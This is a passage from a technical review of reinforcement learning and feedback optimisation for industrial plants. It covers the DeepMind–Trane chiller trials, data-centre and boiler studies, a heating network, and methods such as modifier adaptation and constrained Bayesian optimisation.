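Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to let a learned model choose the settings of two large cooling plants for three months each. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other.

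Reinforcement learning methods learn from experience which action to take in each situation. The core of this system resembles that of the earlier cases, with neural networks fitted to plant data and a solver that searches them for the settings with the lowest predicted energy use. The search was gradient-free, as in the coal study. This time the plants could run the settings it returned, but only in small part because of the solver.

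### Settings that a controller already used

A chiller works like a refrigerator. It takes heat out of one loop of water, which cools the buildings, and passes the heat to a second loop called the condenser water. The condenser water flows to cooling towers outside, where evaporation carries the heat away. Chillers use less power when the condenser water is colder, but the towers use more power to cool it. The best balance depends on the weather, the cooling load and which equipment is running.

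Trane's rules, known as the sequence of operations, turn equipment on and off and choose the setpoints. The learned controller took over these decisions, 12 of them at one site. Seven were continuous: the water temperature for each of three chillers, the cooling-tower temperature, the condenser-water flow, the pressure difference that drives the chilled water, and a water temperature for "free cooling", in which cold weather cools the water without the compressors. The other five were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

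The existing controls could already carry out every one of these settings. The model also took in temperatures and flows that result from running the plant, but the solver could not change them. This restriction rules out the error in the gas-turbine and refinery studies, where the solver could choose quantities that nobody sets.

### From 100,000 candidates to one setting

The surrogate was an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. Each used 50 measurements and the 12 settings to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements with limits would reach in that time. The team retrained the networks every day on data up to that day.

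Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

1. Generate candidates. For each continuous setting, draw random steps up and down from the present value, with small steps more common than large ones. Combine these with the possible numbers of towers and pumps, and drop a combination as soon as it breaks a rule about permitted settings. If more than 100,000 remain, keep a random sample of about that size.
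2. Combine each candidate with the current measurements and run the ten networks. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every prediction.
3. Remove candidates that might break a limit. For an upper limit u, a candidate stays only if μ + σ ≤ u.
4. Rank the rest by predicted energy plus its standard deviation, and send the lowest to the plant.
5. In 5% of rounds, replace step 4 with a random choice that favours candidates with low predicted energy and a high standard deviation.

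The early pruning mattered because the controller had to decide within a minute. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, including every possible equipment count gives about 7 million combinations.

Luo and colleagues drew the size of each step from a log-uniform distribution, which makes a step between 1 and 2 °F as likely as one between 2 and 4 °F. If the permitted steps in a chiller's temperature run from 0.5 to 8 °F, half of the draws are below 2 °F, compared with 20% if all step sizes were equally likely. Most candidates are therefore close to the plant's current settings. COBYLA, the solver in the coal study, took all its steps on the fitted model, whereas the chiller plant carried out each step and returned new measurements before the next one.

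The penalty in step 4 is the ensemble penalty from the previous section with k = 1. Step 3 applies the same caution to the limits, which the published conservative models leave out. But an ensemble penalty does not help when all the networks make the same mistake, as they did in the early versions.

### Records in which the settings hardly changed

The team started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. Its rules are deterministic, so the same conditions always led to the same settings, and many settings never changed in the data. Models fitted to these records predicted well, but their predictions often did not change when the settings did.

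It is easy to see how this happens. If the controller always chooses its settings u from the measurements s by a fixed rule u = g(s), then any model f(s, u) gives the same predictions on the records as

h(s) = f(s, g(s)),

which does not use the settings. The fit and the test error cannot tell the two apart.

Luo and colleagues found that two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. Suppose a rule always runs one chiller below 500 tons and two above. The load then determines the number of chillers, so a network trained on the plant's data can predict power from the load alone. If it does, it predicts the same power for one chiller as for two at 200 tons.

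Here the model has learned no effect, so thousands of candidate setpoints have almost equal predictions, and the solver chooses between them based on small, meaningless variations in the fitted function. For the two pumps that always ran in step, the model had instead learned a large, wrong effect for each pump.

### Testing the model's response to a change

The team found the fault with tests that need no new plant data. In each test, they took a recorded moment, changed one setting, left all the other inputs alone, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change that engineers expect. In one, the chillers' temperature setpoint was 42 °F, and the model had to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved up or down by 0.5 °F. In another, the number of chillers went from two to one.

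Cooling experts supplied the expected relationships, and the team checked them against historical data from similar conditions. They ended up with a few dozen, and combined the results into one score:

score = average over relationships of (average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale).

A lower score is better. It became the main criterion for deciding whether to put a new model into service.

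The noise test in the gas-turbine study also changes the inputs slightly and measures the effect on the output, but it scores a small response as good. A network whose predictions did not depend on its settings would pass perfectly. The chiller test catches that fault because it compares the response with expected values from outside the model. Those values can be wrong, however, and a network that had correctly learned something the experts did not know would get a worse score. The tests also change one setting at a time, so they do not cover combinations.

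The team first reduced the networks' inputs, keeping 50 of the 176 available measurements. For each group of predictions, they started with the settings that directly affect it and added a few important measurements, avoiding those the networks could use in place of the settings. This sometimes increased the prediction error, and in those cases choosing a model by test error alone would have favoured the worse one. The team accepted the increase because the networks now responded more realistically to the settings.

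### Why the team threw away most of its data

Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, which mattered because these pumps use a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data from days when the learned controller had run the plant, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the strong correlations in the old data prevented the model from separating the pumps' effect from everything else. This can only be part of the explanation, because in a linear regression with the right formula, adding rows in which the pumps never vary does not worsen the estimate of their effect.

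A neural network can miss the pumps' effect when old rows far outnumber new ones. Suppose that leaving out the pumps adds an average squared error of e on the new rows and nothing on the old ones. With ten old rows for every new one, learning the pumps' effect lowers the average error over the whole data set by only e/11. The old rows may also no longer have matched the plant. Chillers lose efficiency as deposits build up in their heat exchangers, and temperature sensors drift. Engineers also made several changes during the experiment to the software that passes settings to the equipment. Giving new rows more weight might have worked as well as deleting the old ones, but the paper does not compare the two.

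Only one new row of data arrived every five minutes, or 288 a day, and the managers expected the learned controller to match the old rules within a few weeks. But the rows were informative, because the controller varied its settings and deliberately tried ones with uncertain effects about 14 times a day.

This remedy is hard to start because the plant produces such data only once a learned controller is running, so the first controller has to rely on the old records. A building can run on a mediocre controller for a few weeks if something else keeps the temperatures within limits, but the operators of a boiler or a cement kiln would be less willing to accept one.

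### Writing down what operators know

The other large job was to turn the managers' knowledge into inequalities. A facility manager can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable, but has never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on settings and 24 on measurements.

The controller could guarantee that it met the 59 constraints, because it chose the settings. The 24 constraints depended on predictions and on the weather, so occasional violations were unavoidable. Some constraints were complicated, such as the upper limit for one temperature, which was calculated from six measurements and values chosen by managers, using a formula with several nested minima and maxima.

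Rules that are each sensible can together exclude every possible setting. In an invented example, at least two condenser pumps must run, each must carry at least 1,000 gallons a minute, and the total flow must stay below 1,800 when only one chiller is on. With one chiller running, no flow satisfies all three rules. In the experiments, the team noticed such conflicts when the controller produced no settings, and then worked with Trane to find out which rules were necessary.

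Over-strict constraints were harder to spot, because the learned controller kept working but saved less energy. The team found them by comparing its decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the old controller had used a setting that the learned controller would have chosen if the written constraints had not prohibited it, so the team relaxed those constraints. Box bounds usually have the opposite problem, permitting far more than the plant can do.

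The team wrote rules for the number of chillers running and left the remaining settings to the model. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller needs a prediction that the others can carry the load for the next two hours. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team also did not let the controller change the order in which the chillers start and stop, because the effects of such a change take weeks to appear.

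The last safeguards were outside the model. The building management system checked each setting and could change it before passing it to the equipment. Trane's rules took back control if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a setting. Staff on either side could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and an operator had to switch it back on by hand.

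A limit on a measured temperature controls the real temperature only if the sensor is accurate. At one point the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F, and the chillers' sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor in that pipe. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which put the pipe's reading at its limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the chillers' sensors were reading high. If the pipe's sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the managers had intended.

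### How firm the savings are

The experiment is much better designed than the ten-minute trial at the coal plant. The controllers alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. They had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, so the savings over a typical neglected plant might be larger.

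The paper gives no confidence intervals for the 9% and 13%. Such intervals can be wide. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two controllers for a month each in an occupied house. The reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9% of heat-pump energy compared with a constant setpoint, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. It also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. If a chiller plant were as variable as that house, a three-month test would have an interval of about ±10 percentage points, and a 9% saving could be due to chance. A plant that serves several buildings is probably much steadier, but only the missing intervals would show whether chance could explain the saving.

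The savings may also differ over a full year. The tests took place in the months between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were larger in cool weather at low load than when the equipment ran near its capacity. A hot summer, when a chiller plant uses the most energy, would probably lower the percentage saved.

The team measured only the chiller plant's energy use. Warmer chilled water saves energy there, but the fans inside the buildings may have to move more air to give the same cooling. The temperature limits restrict this effect but do not remove it.

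It is also unclear how much of the saving required a learned model. Part of the saving came from colder condenser water. Trane's rules kept the water temperature setpoint fixed, and the learned controller usually chose a lower one. A few extra lines in Trane's rules to lower the setpoint in suitable weather might have captured some of that saving. The new hand-written rules for how many chillers to run may also have contributed, since this is one of the most important decisions in the plant.

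Luo and colleagues say they could not assess their eight remedies individually. These include the sensitivity tests, the new choice of inputs, the deletion of old data and the rewritten constraints. Removing each in turn for three months would take two years at each site, and the plants would have changed in the meantime. The results therefore support the whole package, including the engineers' continued adjustments during the test, but do not show that the ensemble penalty or any other single part was necessary.

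### Air cooling in a Chinese data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that used only the old controllers' data. The researchers controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for over 2,000 hours in total during 2024. Offline reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function from measurements to settings, from a fixed set of records without testing any settings on the plant. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

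The policy directly set each cooling unit's fan and cold-water valve every five minutes. It replaced the PID controller that had previously adjusted these manipulated variables, so the two did not conflict. To avoid sudden moves, the team applied the average of the policy's last five outputs, which delayed its response by about ten minutes.

The old records had the same defect as those from the chiller plants, because some fans had run at a nearly constant speed for long periods. Zhan and colleagues dealt with this in training, where the policy π maximises

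λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − inconsistency.

Here Q is the predicted long-run reward, λ sets its weight, and a is the recorded action in the same situation. The second term keeps the policy close to past operation. The third uses two networks, one predicting the change from the present state to the next and the other predicting the change back. The two changes should be equal and opposite, and the penalty grows when they are not, but as with the gas turbine's networks, the predictions can agree and still be wrong.

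The operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them (11 in Room A and 10 in Room B). The table gives the power used by all of each room's cooling units as a percentage of the power used by its servers.

| Units under the policy | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
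| All | October–November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The paper reports these reductions of 14% to 21% without any violation of the temperature limits. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 7% slower cuts its power by about 20%. Sharing the work evenly also saves power. Two fans at 60% speed use 25% less power than one at 80% and one at 40%, although the total speed is the same.

The comparisons are weaker than those at the chiller plants because the two controllers did not alternate. Full control in the autumn was compared with a baseline of two days in May. In the longest test, the policy ran for 14 days in June and July, and the PID controllers ran for the next 14. The policy did better at every server load, but other conditions could have changed between the two periods. Records from the days before and after each handover to full control also show a clear drop, which makes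 a seasonal explanation less likely.

Controlling only some of the units raises a question that Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out for heated rooms. If a controller lets one room get cooler, heat flows in from the next room, whose heating then works harder. When energy prices change slowly, the overstatement is

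(reported saving − true saving) / true saving = α₁₂ / α₁₀,

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the two rooms and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled room to the outside. In their simulated example the controlled room saved $1.83 over five days, or 18%, but its neighbour cost $1.21 more. The building as a whole saved $0.62, which is 1.5%. Of 80 field papers on commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly allowed for this effect.

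The figures for the server rooms largely avoid the error, since they include the units that the policy did not control. But they leave out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The policy ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further, which shifts some of the work to the chillers and pumps. Zhan and colleagues checked the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water and found no noticeable change. Two server rooms may be too small a part of a large data centre to affect either noticeably.

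The abstract reports a 14–21% saving "in the DC cooling system", which is easy to misread as a share of all cooling energy. The paper says cooling typically uses 30–40% of a data centre's energy. If it uses 30% here and the servers use the rest, the air-cooling units in Room B account for only about a seventh of the cooling energy, and the saving is about 3% of all cooling energy.

Unlike the chiller team, Zhan and colleagues could test parts of their method separately, on a small rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. In six-hour runs, removing the consistency penalty made the cooling less efficient. They also tried conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted value of unfamiliar actions much as conservative models lower the predictions for unfamiliar designs. That controller let the air get warmer than the limit, so pessimism about the reward does not guarantee that temperatures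 stay within limits. The rig's controller chose only one temperature setpoint, whereas the policy in Room A set 22 fan speeds and valve openings, so the rig results are weak evidence of how much each part of the method contributed in Room A.

### Combustion advice for coal boilers

Two of the data-centre researchers had earlier applied offline reinforcement learning to coal-fired boilers. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a system installed at four power plants in China. They fitted a neural network to one or two years of records and used it as a simulator to train a policy with 30 to 50 outputs. The policy recommended changes, and human operators made them.

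Two filters protected the training from errors in the simulator. The first added small random noise to the inputs and discarded simulated steps whose predictions changed too much. The second estimated how common each combination of measurements and settings was in the records. If this density p was below a threshold l, it reduced the reward r to

r / (1 + κ(l − p)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

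The density filter is a soft data boundary like the one described for the engine problem. The noise filter has the same weakness as the gas turbine's noise test, because a simulator that had failed to learn a valve's effect would pass easily.

The field tests lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours each. At the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% above its starting value at three loads. The highest point in a fluctuating series tends to overstate the gain, for the same reason that a solver's best prediction does. If an hour gives ten independent readings with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the highest will be about 0.3% above the average even when nothing has improved. The unburned carbon in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature also fell, which is consistent with better combustion. The tests included no comparison period under the usual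 settings, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the recommendations.

### A heating network where the saving disappeared

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran stably but did not produce the expected saving. The plant, a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a gas boiler, two engines that produce both heat and electricity, and a hot water store. The team trained the controller on a simulator built from physical equations and adjusted to plant data, not on a surrogate fitted to records alone.

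The controller had many of the protections used at the chiller plants. It worked through the existing controls, which still handled the pumps and valves. It could set each heat source only to off or one of two predefined setpoints, and the store only to charge, discharge or idle. Another rule kept each engine running for at least three hours after it started. If the temperature in a second storage tank left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

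| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. In three days on the real network, it cost 4% more than the rules, and the water fell short of its target temperature by three times as much as under them. The cost difference of 0.3 cents is weak evidence, because three days is a short test and the two real runs started from different conditions, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

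Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas were within about 6% of the measured ones. But several of its adjusted parameters had ended at the edges of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. The controller also behaved oddly in both settings, never using the second engine and repeatedly switching the store between charging and discharging. The switching steadied the temperatures but did not take advantage of changes in electricity prices.

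## Optimisation that uses feedback from the running process

Feedback methods change the setpoints by a limited amount, wait for the plant to settle, compare the measured result with the model's prediction, correct the model and then choose the next change. The chiller controller already worked roughly like this, with mostly small steps and daily retraining. Most of the methods below come from real-time optimisation, the economic layer of plant control, and add explicit rules for choosing the size of each step and correcting the model.

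### Dividing the measured saving by the predicted one

COBYLA's trust region in the coal study depended only on the fitted trees. Here, measurements from the plant determine the size of the next step. After each step, engineers calculate

ρ = measured improvement / predicted improvement.

A common rule halves the limit if ρ is below 0.25, doubles it if ρ is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the step brought no improvement, the plant returns to its previous setting.

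Suppose that moving a setpoint by u saves 2.5u − 0.5u² dollars an hour. The engineers know only the slope at the current setting, so their model is a straight line with that slope. With the first move limited to 4, the model predicts a saving of $10 an hour, but the plant saves $2. The ratio of actual to predicted saving is 0.2, so the limit drops to 2. The slope is negative at the new setting, and the model predicts that moving back by 2 will save another $3 an hour. The plant saves another $1, which gives a ratio of 0.33 and leaves the limit at 2.

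| Move | Setting | Predicted saving | Measured saving | ρ | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 → 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 → 4, then back | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 → 3, then back | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 → 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The fifth move reaches the best setting, with a total saving of 3.125. A more cautious first limit of 1 would have given a predicted saving of 2.5, a measured saving of 2 and a ratio of 0.8, so the limit would have doubled.

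On a real plant, the engineers would probably stop after the second move. If hourly costs have a standard deviation of $1, they would need to run the plant for about 500 hours at each setting before a saving of $0.125 an hour was two standard errors above zero.

Shrinking the limit also helps only if the model slopes the right way at the current setting. Suppose the two pumps are both at half output, the solver uses the faulty model y = 3x₁ − x₂, and each pump may move by 0.1. The solver turns the first pump up and the second down. The model predicts 0.4 more flow, but the real flow stays the same. The ratio is zero for this step and every smaller one, so the limit shrinks towards zero. The rule prevents harm, but the solver never reaches full output on both pumps, which would double the flow.

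### Correcting the model's values and slopes

Modifier adaptation fixes the slopes. It keeps the model but adds corrections measured at the current settings xₖ, and the solver then works on

minimise f(x) + λ_fᵀ(x − xₖ)

subject to g(x) + ε + λ_gᵀ(x − xₖ) ≤ 0.

With the subscript p for the plant, the corrections are

ε = g_p(xₖ) − g(xₖ),

λ_g = ∇g_p(xₖ) − ∇g(xₖ),

λ_f = ∇f_p(xₖ) − ∇f(xₖ).

The term ε shifts each constraint to its measured value, and the λ terms tilt the constraints and the objective to their measured slopes.

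In the pump example, years of records could not separate the two pumps' effects, so the engineers raise each pump's output slightly on its own. They find that each pump adds one unit of flow per unit of output. The model's slopes are 3 and −1, so the corrections are −2 and +2, and the corrected model is 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₁ + 2x₂ = x₁ + x₂. This is the true formula, and the solver now turns both pumps up.

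If the procedure settles at a point, the corrected model has the same constraint values and slopes there as the plant. The point then satisfies the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum, however wrong the original model was. The procedure need not settle, though, so engineers usually apply only part of each new correction:

new correction = (1 − η) × old correction + η × measured difference,

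where η is between 0 and 1. Choosing such factors takes some trial and error. A related method, online feedback optimisation, adjusts the plant's inputs directly by steps along an estimated slope, and Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications*, reduce its tuning to how much the inputs and the objective may change in one iteration. Operators can judge those numbers more easily than η. In simulations of a gas-lift process and a stirred reactor, the method did better than standard manual tuning.

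### A model that curves the wrong way

Modifier adaptation can fail because its corrections leave the model's curvature unchanged. Suppose the plant's cost is (x − 1)² and the model's is −0.5x². At the true optimum, x = 1, the correction correctly makes the model's slope zero. But the corrected model has a maximum there, so a solver that minimises it moves to one of the bounds.

Curvature with the right sign can still be too weak. If the plant's cost has curvature h_p near its optimum and the model's has h_m, each full correction multiplies the distance from the optimum by

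1 − h_p/h_m.

If the model and the plant have the same curvature, the optimiser reaches the optimum in one step. If the model's curvature is less than half the plant's, each step overshoots by more than the last. A trust region prevents this, and *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (2013) shows that basic modifier adaptation without constraints is a simplified trust-region method. It uses established trust-region theory to propose a version that converges from any starting point.

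Costello, François and colleagues wrote in *Modifier Adaptation for Constrained Closed-Loop Systems* (2014) that any reasonable model was likely to have the right curvature. This is more plausible for physical models than for neural networks. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings simulated a vinyl acetate plant with a single optimum and trained two kinds of model on its data. The hybrid models combined exact mass balances with neural networks for the reaction rates, while the black-box models learned the whole reactor from data. The training data covered the entire region in which the solver later searched, so the models never had to extrapolate.

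On validation data, the hybrid models trained on concentrations had errors of about 2% of the mean concentrations, and the black-box models about 5%. Many of these models had several false optima. In the worst cases, the recommended setpoints lost just over 30% of the plant's profit with a hybrid model and over 50% with a black-box one. Small model errors can cause such large losses because profit at the optimum is only 7.4% of revenue. A 30% loss of profit is about 2% of revenue, roughly the size of the hybrid models' error.

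Confining the solver to the region covered by the data could not have prevented these losses, because it never left that region. One measurement at the recommended setpoint would have revealed the shortfall. But one hybrid model had an optimum near a saddle point, where the predicted profit curves up in one direction and down in another. Dake and colleagues warn that modifier adaptation would not converge there, though they did not run it.

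### What it costs to measure a slope

The simplest way to measure the slope of the cost with respect to a setting is to shift that setting by Δ, wait for the plant to settle, and divide the change in cost by Δ. If each cost measurement has a random error σ, the slope has a random error of √2σ/Δ. A larger shift reduces this error but increases the bias, which is about half the curvature times Δ.

In the example with five moves, the true slope at the start is 2.5 and the curvature has a magnitude of 1. With σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.1 gives a random error of 1.4, which makes the slope estimate nearly useless. A shift of 1 cuts the random error to 0.14 but biases the estimate by 0.5. A shift of about 0.5 gives the smallest total error, typically about 0.4. Near the optimum, where the true slope is close to zero, even this error can send the next step in the wrong direction.

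Estimating the plant's slopes requires shifting each setting separately, so the number of trials grows with the number of decision variables. In *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues call this estimation the biggest burden of modifier adaptation. They instead fit a Gaussian process to the plant-model mismatch measured at earlier steps, add it to a physical model, and optimise within a trust region. Far from the measurements, the Gaussian process tends to a constant, so the physical model determines the slopes there. Their simulated cases include a photobioreactor with a dozen decision variables.

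### Sending setpoints to a controller nobody has modelled

Standard modifier adaptation needs the plant and the model to have the same inputs. On a controlled plant they often don't: the model may take feed rates and temperatures, while operators can enter only setpoints. Costello and colleagues cite an 80 MW waste incinerator as an industrial example, and note that engineers often know little about control systems that an outside firm installed. Their procedure repeats four steps:

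1. Solve the corrected model for the manipulated variables u.
2. Use the model to calculate the values c(u) that the controlled quantities would have, and send those to the plant as setpoints.
3. Measure the plant's cost and constraints, and their slopes with respect to the setpoints.
4. Convert the model's slopes into the same terms and update the corrections.

The conversion in step 4 is the chain rule. If opening a furnace's fuel valve by one point raises the oil temperature by 2 °C and the cost by $6 an hour, the model's slope is $3 per degree. With several variables, the cost correction is

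λ = ∂f_p/∂c_s − (∂f/∂u)(∂c/∂u)⁺,

where c_s lists the setpoints and the superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse.

The test used a simulated Williams–Otto reactor, a standard problem in which raw materials A and B react to form two products and a by-product, G. Operators chose setpoints for the fraction of A left in the reactor and the feed rate of B. Costello and colleagues deliberately gave the reactor a poor controller. It supplied 2 kg/s more of B than requested, tied the feed of A to the feed of B, and let the fraction of A settle at 1.5 times its setpoint. The model included two reactions instead of the reactor's three and did not describe the controller.

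Starting from three versions of this model, the method converged to the plant's best setpoints. At the optimum the fraction of A is at its limit of 0.09, so the right setpoint is 0.06, and the optimiser found it without being given the factor of 1.5. The same approach would suit the cement kiln, which would receive only a pressure setpoint. The measured slopes would then include the effect of the controller's changes to the fan.

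In a simulation without measurement noise, each iteration needed three settled plant runs, for a total of 60 over the 20 iterations shown. The reactor also violated the limit on A for most of the search, because the guarantee covers only the final point.

### Letting simple controllers hold the constraints

*ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) avoids that breach by having controllers handle the constraints. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to measured costs and picks each new trial by weighing predicted cost against uncertainty. It needs no gradients or process model. But ordinary Bayesian optimisation can jump anywhere in the search range, and on a plant a bad jump may keep a limit broken until the next update.

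Krishnamoorthy's test also used the Williams–Otto reactor. The fraction of G must not exceed 0.08, and the fraction of A must not exceed 0.12. One simple controller holds G at a setpoint by adjusting the reactor temperature, and another holds A at a setpoint by adjusting the feed of B. The optimiser chooses only the two setpoints, from 0.07 to 0.08 for G and from 0.07 to 0.12 for A. Unlike in the earlier cases, the upper ends of these ranges are the real constraints, so any pair of setpoints the optimiser chooses satisfies both limits if the controllers can reach it.

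Krishnamoorthy proves that the total violation at steady state is zero, whichever rule picks the trials. The proof assumes that the controllers reach every setpoint in the range. This assumption can fail, for example when the reactor is already at its highest temperature and the first controller has nothing left to adjust. Krishnamoorthy therefore advises against pairing an important constraint with an input that has tight limits. If there are more constraints than inputs, selectors decide which controller acts on each input.

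Krishnamoorthy picked trials using the lower confidence bound. Because the aim is to minimise a cost, the bound favours uncertain settings here instead of avoiding them, which is acceptable only because every setting in the box is within the limits.

The feed rate of A, a disturbance, started at 1 kg/s, rose to 1.9 kg/s after 10 hours and returned to 1 kg/s after 25 hours. At the low feed rate, the best fraction of A was below its limit of 0.12, and the optimiser found it by trial. At the high feed rate, the optimiser moved to the limit without requesting a higher fraction. When the feed rate dropped again, the optimiser returned to the earlier optimum in a single step, because the Gaussian process takes the feed rate as an input and already had data for the low rate.

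For comparison, Krishnamoorthy cites earlier tests with Doyle on the same reactor, in which conventional constrained Bayesian optimisation often tried setpoints far beyond the limits. A "safe" version avoided them but needed a separate, carefully calibrated Gaussian process for each constraint, whereas the new method needs only one, for the cost. The 2024 paper gives no side-by-side profit or violation figures for the three methods, so it is unclear whether the new one also finds the optimum faster. The test was also fairly easy, because Krishnamoorthy expected the limit on G to be active and built this into the search, which left the fraction of A as the main unknown.

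### Safe once settled

When the feed of A nearly doubled at 10 hours, the fraction of A exceeded 0.12 for a while. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers violations only after the plant has settled.

The gas-separation unit of Rebello and colleagues had the same problem in a worse form. Their optimiser applied each new operating point in a single move, without a trust region. With no disturbance, five successive optima met every constraint at steady state. But after the first move, the methane purity fell to 74% and stayed below its 90% minimum for three cycles. After the third move, the carbon dioxide purity was below its minimum for seven cycles.

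How much this matters depends on the constraint. A storage tank may blend away a few cycles of impure gas, whereas a furnace trip responds to the temperature at each moment. Engineers can change setpoints gradually or keep them some distance inside the limit, but gradual changes lengthen every iteration and the margin costs money all the time.

### The trials needed to retrain a surrogate

Rebello and colleagues correct their surrogate by retraining it on new plant data. In each cycle, they measure how far the methane purity has fallen below its value after the last optimisation, as a fraction of that value, and add the result to a running total. Retraining starts when the total reaches 0.20, for example after 20 cycles at 1% below the reference value.

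Retraining began 21 cycles after the feed's carbon dioxide rose, a change the network could not detect. The team ran 45 trials with each setting varied by up to 40%, and 43 of them settled. Retraining cut the network's purity error from 9.3 to 0.9 percentage points. At the new optimum, the predicted purity was 92.2% but the measured purity was 90.3%, so the model's error used up almost all of the 2-point margin above the 90% limit.

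Running the 45 trials in a row on a real unit would take six to eight days, because a cycle lasted nearly 13 minutes at the old settings and the unit took 16 to 20 cycles to settle after most moves. Much of the product made in that time would probably be below specification. The paper reports only four cycles below the purity limit after the correction, but that count starts at the final move and so excludes the trials. Each simulated trial also began from the same column state, which a real plant could not restore.

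In a second test, the material that adsorbs carbon dioxide slowly lost half its capacity, and retraining began when it still had 85%. Retraining on trials spread over the remaining decline gave a final purity of 88.6%, below the limit, while retraining on trials at the final capacity gave 92.6%. The problem here is worse than in the first test, because no plant can run trials on material that has not aged yet. Those data would have to come from a physical simulator.

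### A process that restarts every cycle

Trials are much cheaper in injection moulding, where a machine presses molten plastic into a mould, lets it cool and starts again. A bad trial may waste a single part, although very bad settings can damage the machine. In *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding*, Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues (2026) calculate the settings for the next cycle while the part cools. They tune the parameters of the controller that holds the pressure in the mould, not its setpoint.

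A neural model of the machine predicts the cost of new parameters, and a Gaussian process uses data from past cycles to correct this prediction. The solver minimises the predicted cost plus 1.645 standard deviations, searching only inside a box around the best parameters so far. The box grows by 10% after an improvement and shrinks by 10% after a failure.

This rule compares each result only with the best earlier one and ignores the predicted improvement. A saving of 2 would count as a success and widen the box even if the model had predicted 10. The small factor limits this effect, since the box needs about seven successes in a row to double.

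Ahlers and colleagues simulated 50 runs of 20 iterations for each of three controllers, with up to 30 parameters. The local method's lowest cost matched or beat that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and its cost never exceeded that of the starting controller. With 30 parameters, the ordinary method did not improve on the starting controller. However, only the local method had a model of the machine, so the comparison does not separate the effect of small steps from the effect of the model. Ahlers and colleagues note that the first steps were very small, and they have yet to test the method on a real machine.

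### Accuracy only where the path goes

A surrogate for this kind of work only has to be accurate for the conditions the plant will pass through. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* applies this idea to a small glider. A solver optimises the glider's wing shape and flight path together, while a neural network predicts the forces on the wing and returns a confidence between 0 and 1.

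After each change of shape, the solver calculates the best flight path and finds the combinations of air speed and wing angle along it. It then requires a confidence of at least 0.6 at and near those combinations. A fixed validity domain would have to cover every condition in advance and might reject good wings because of manoeuvres they never make.

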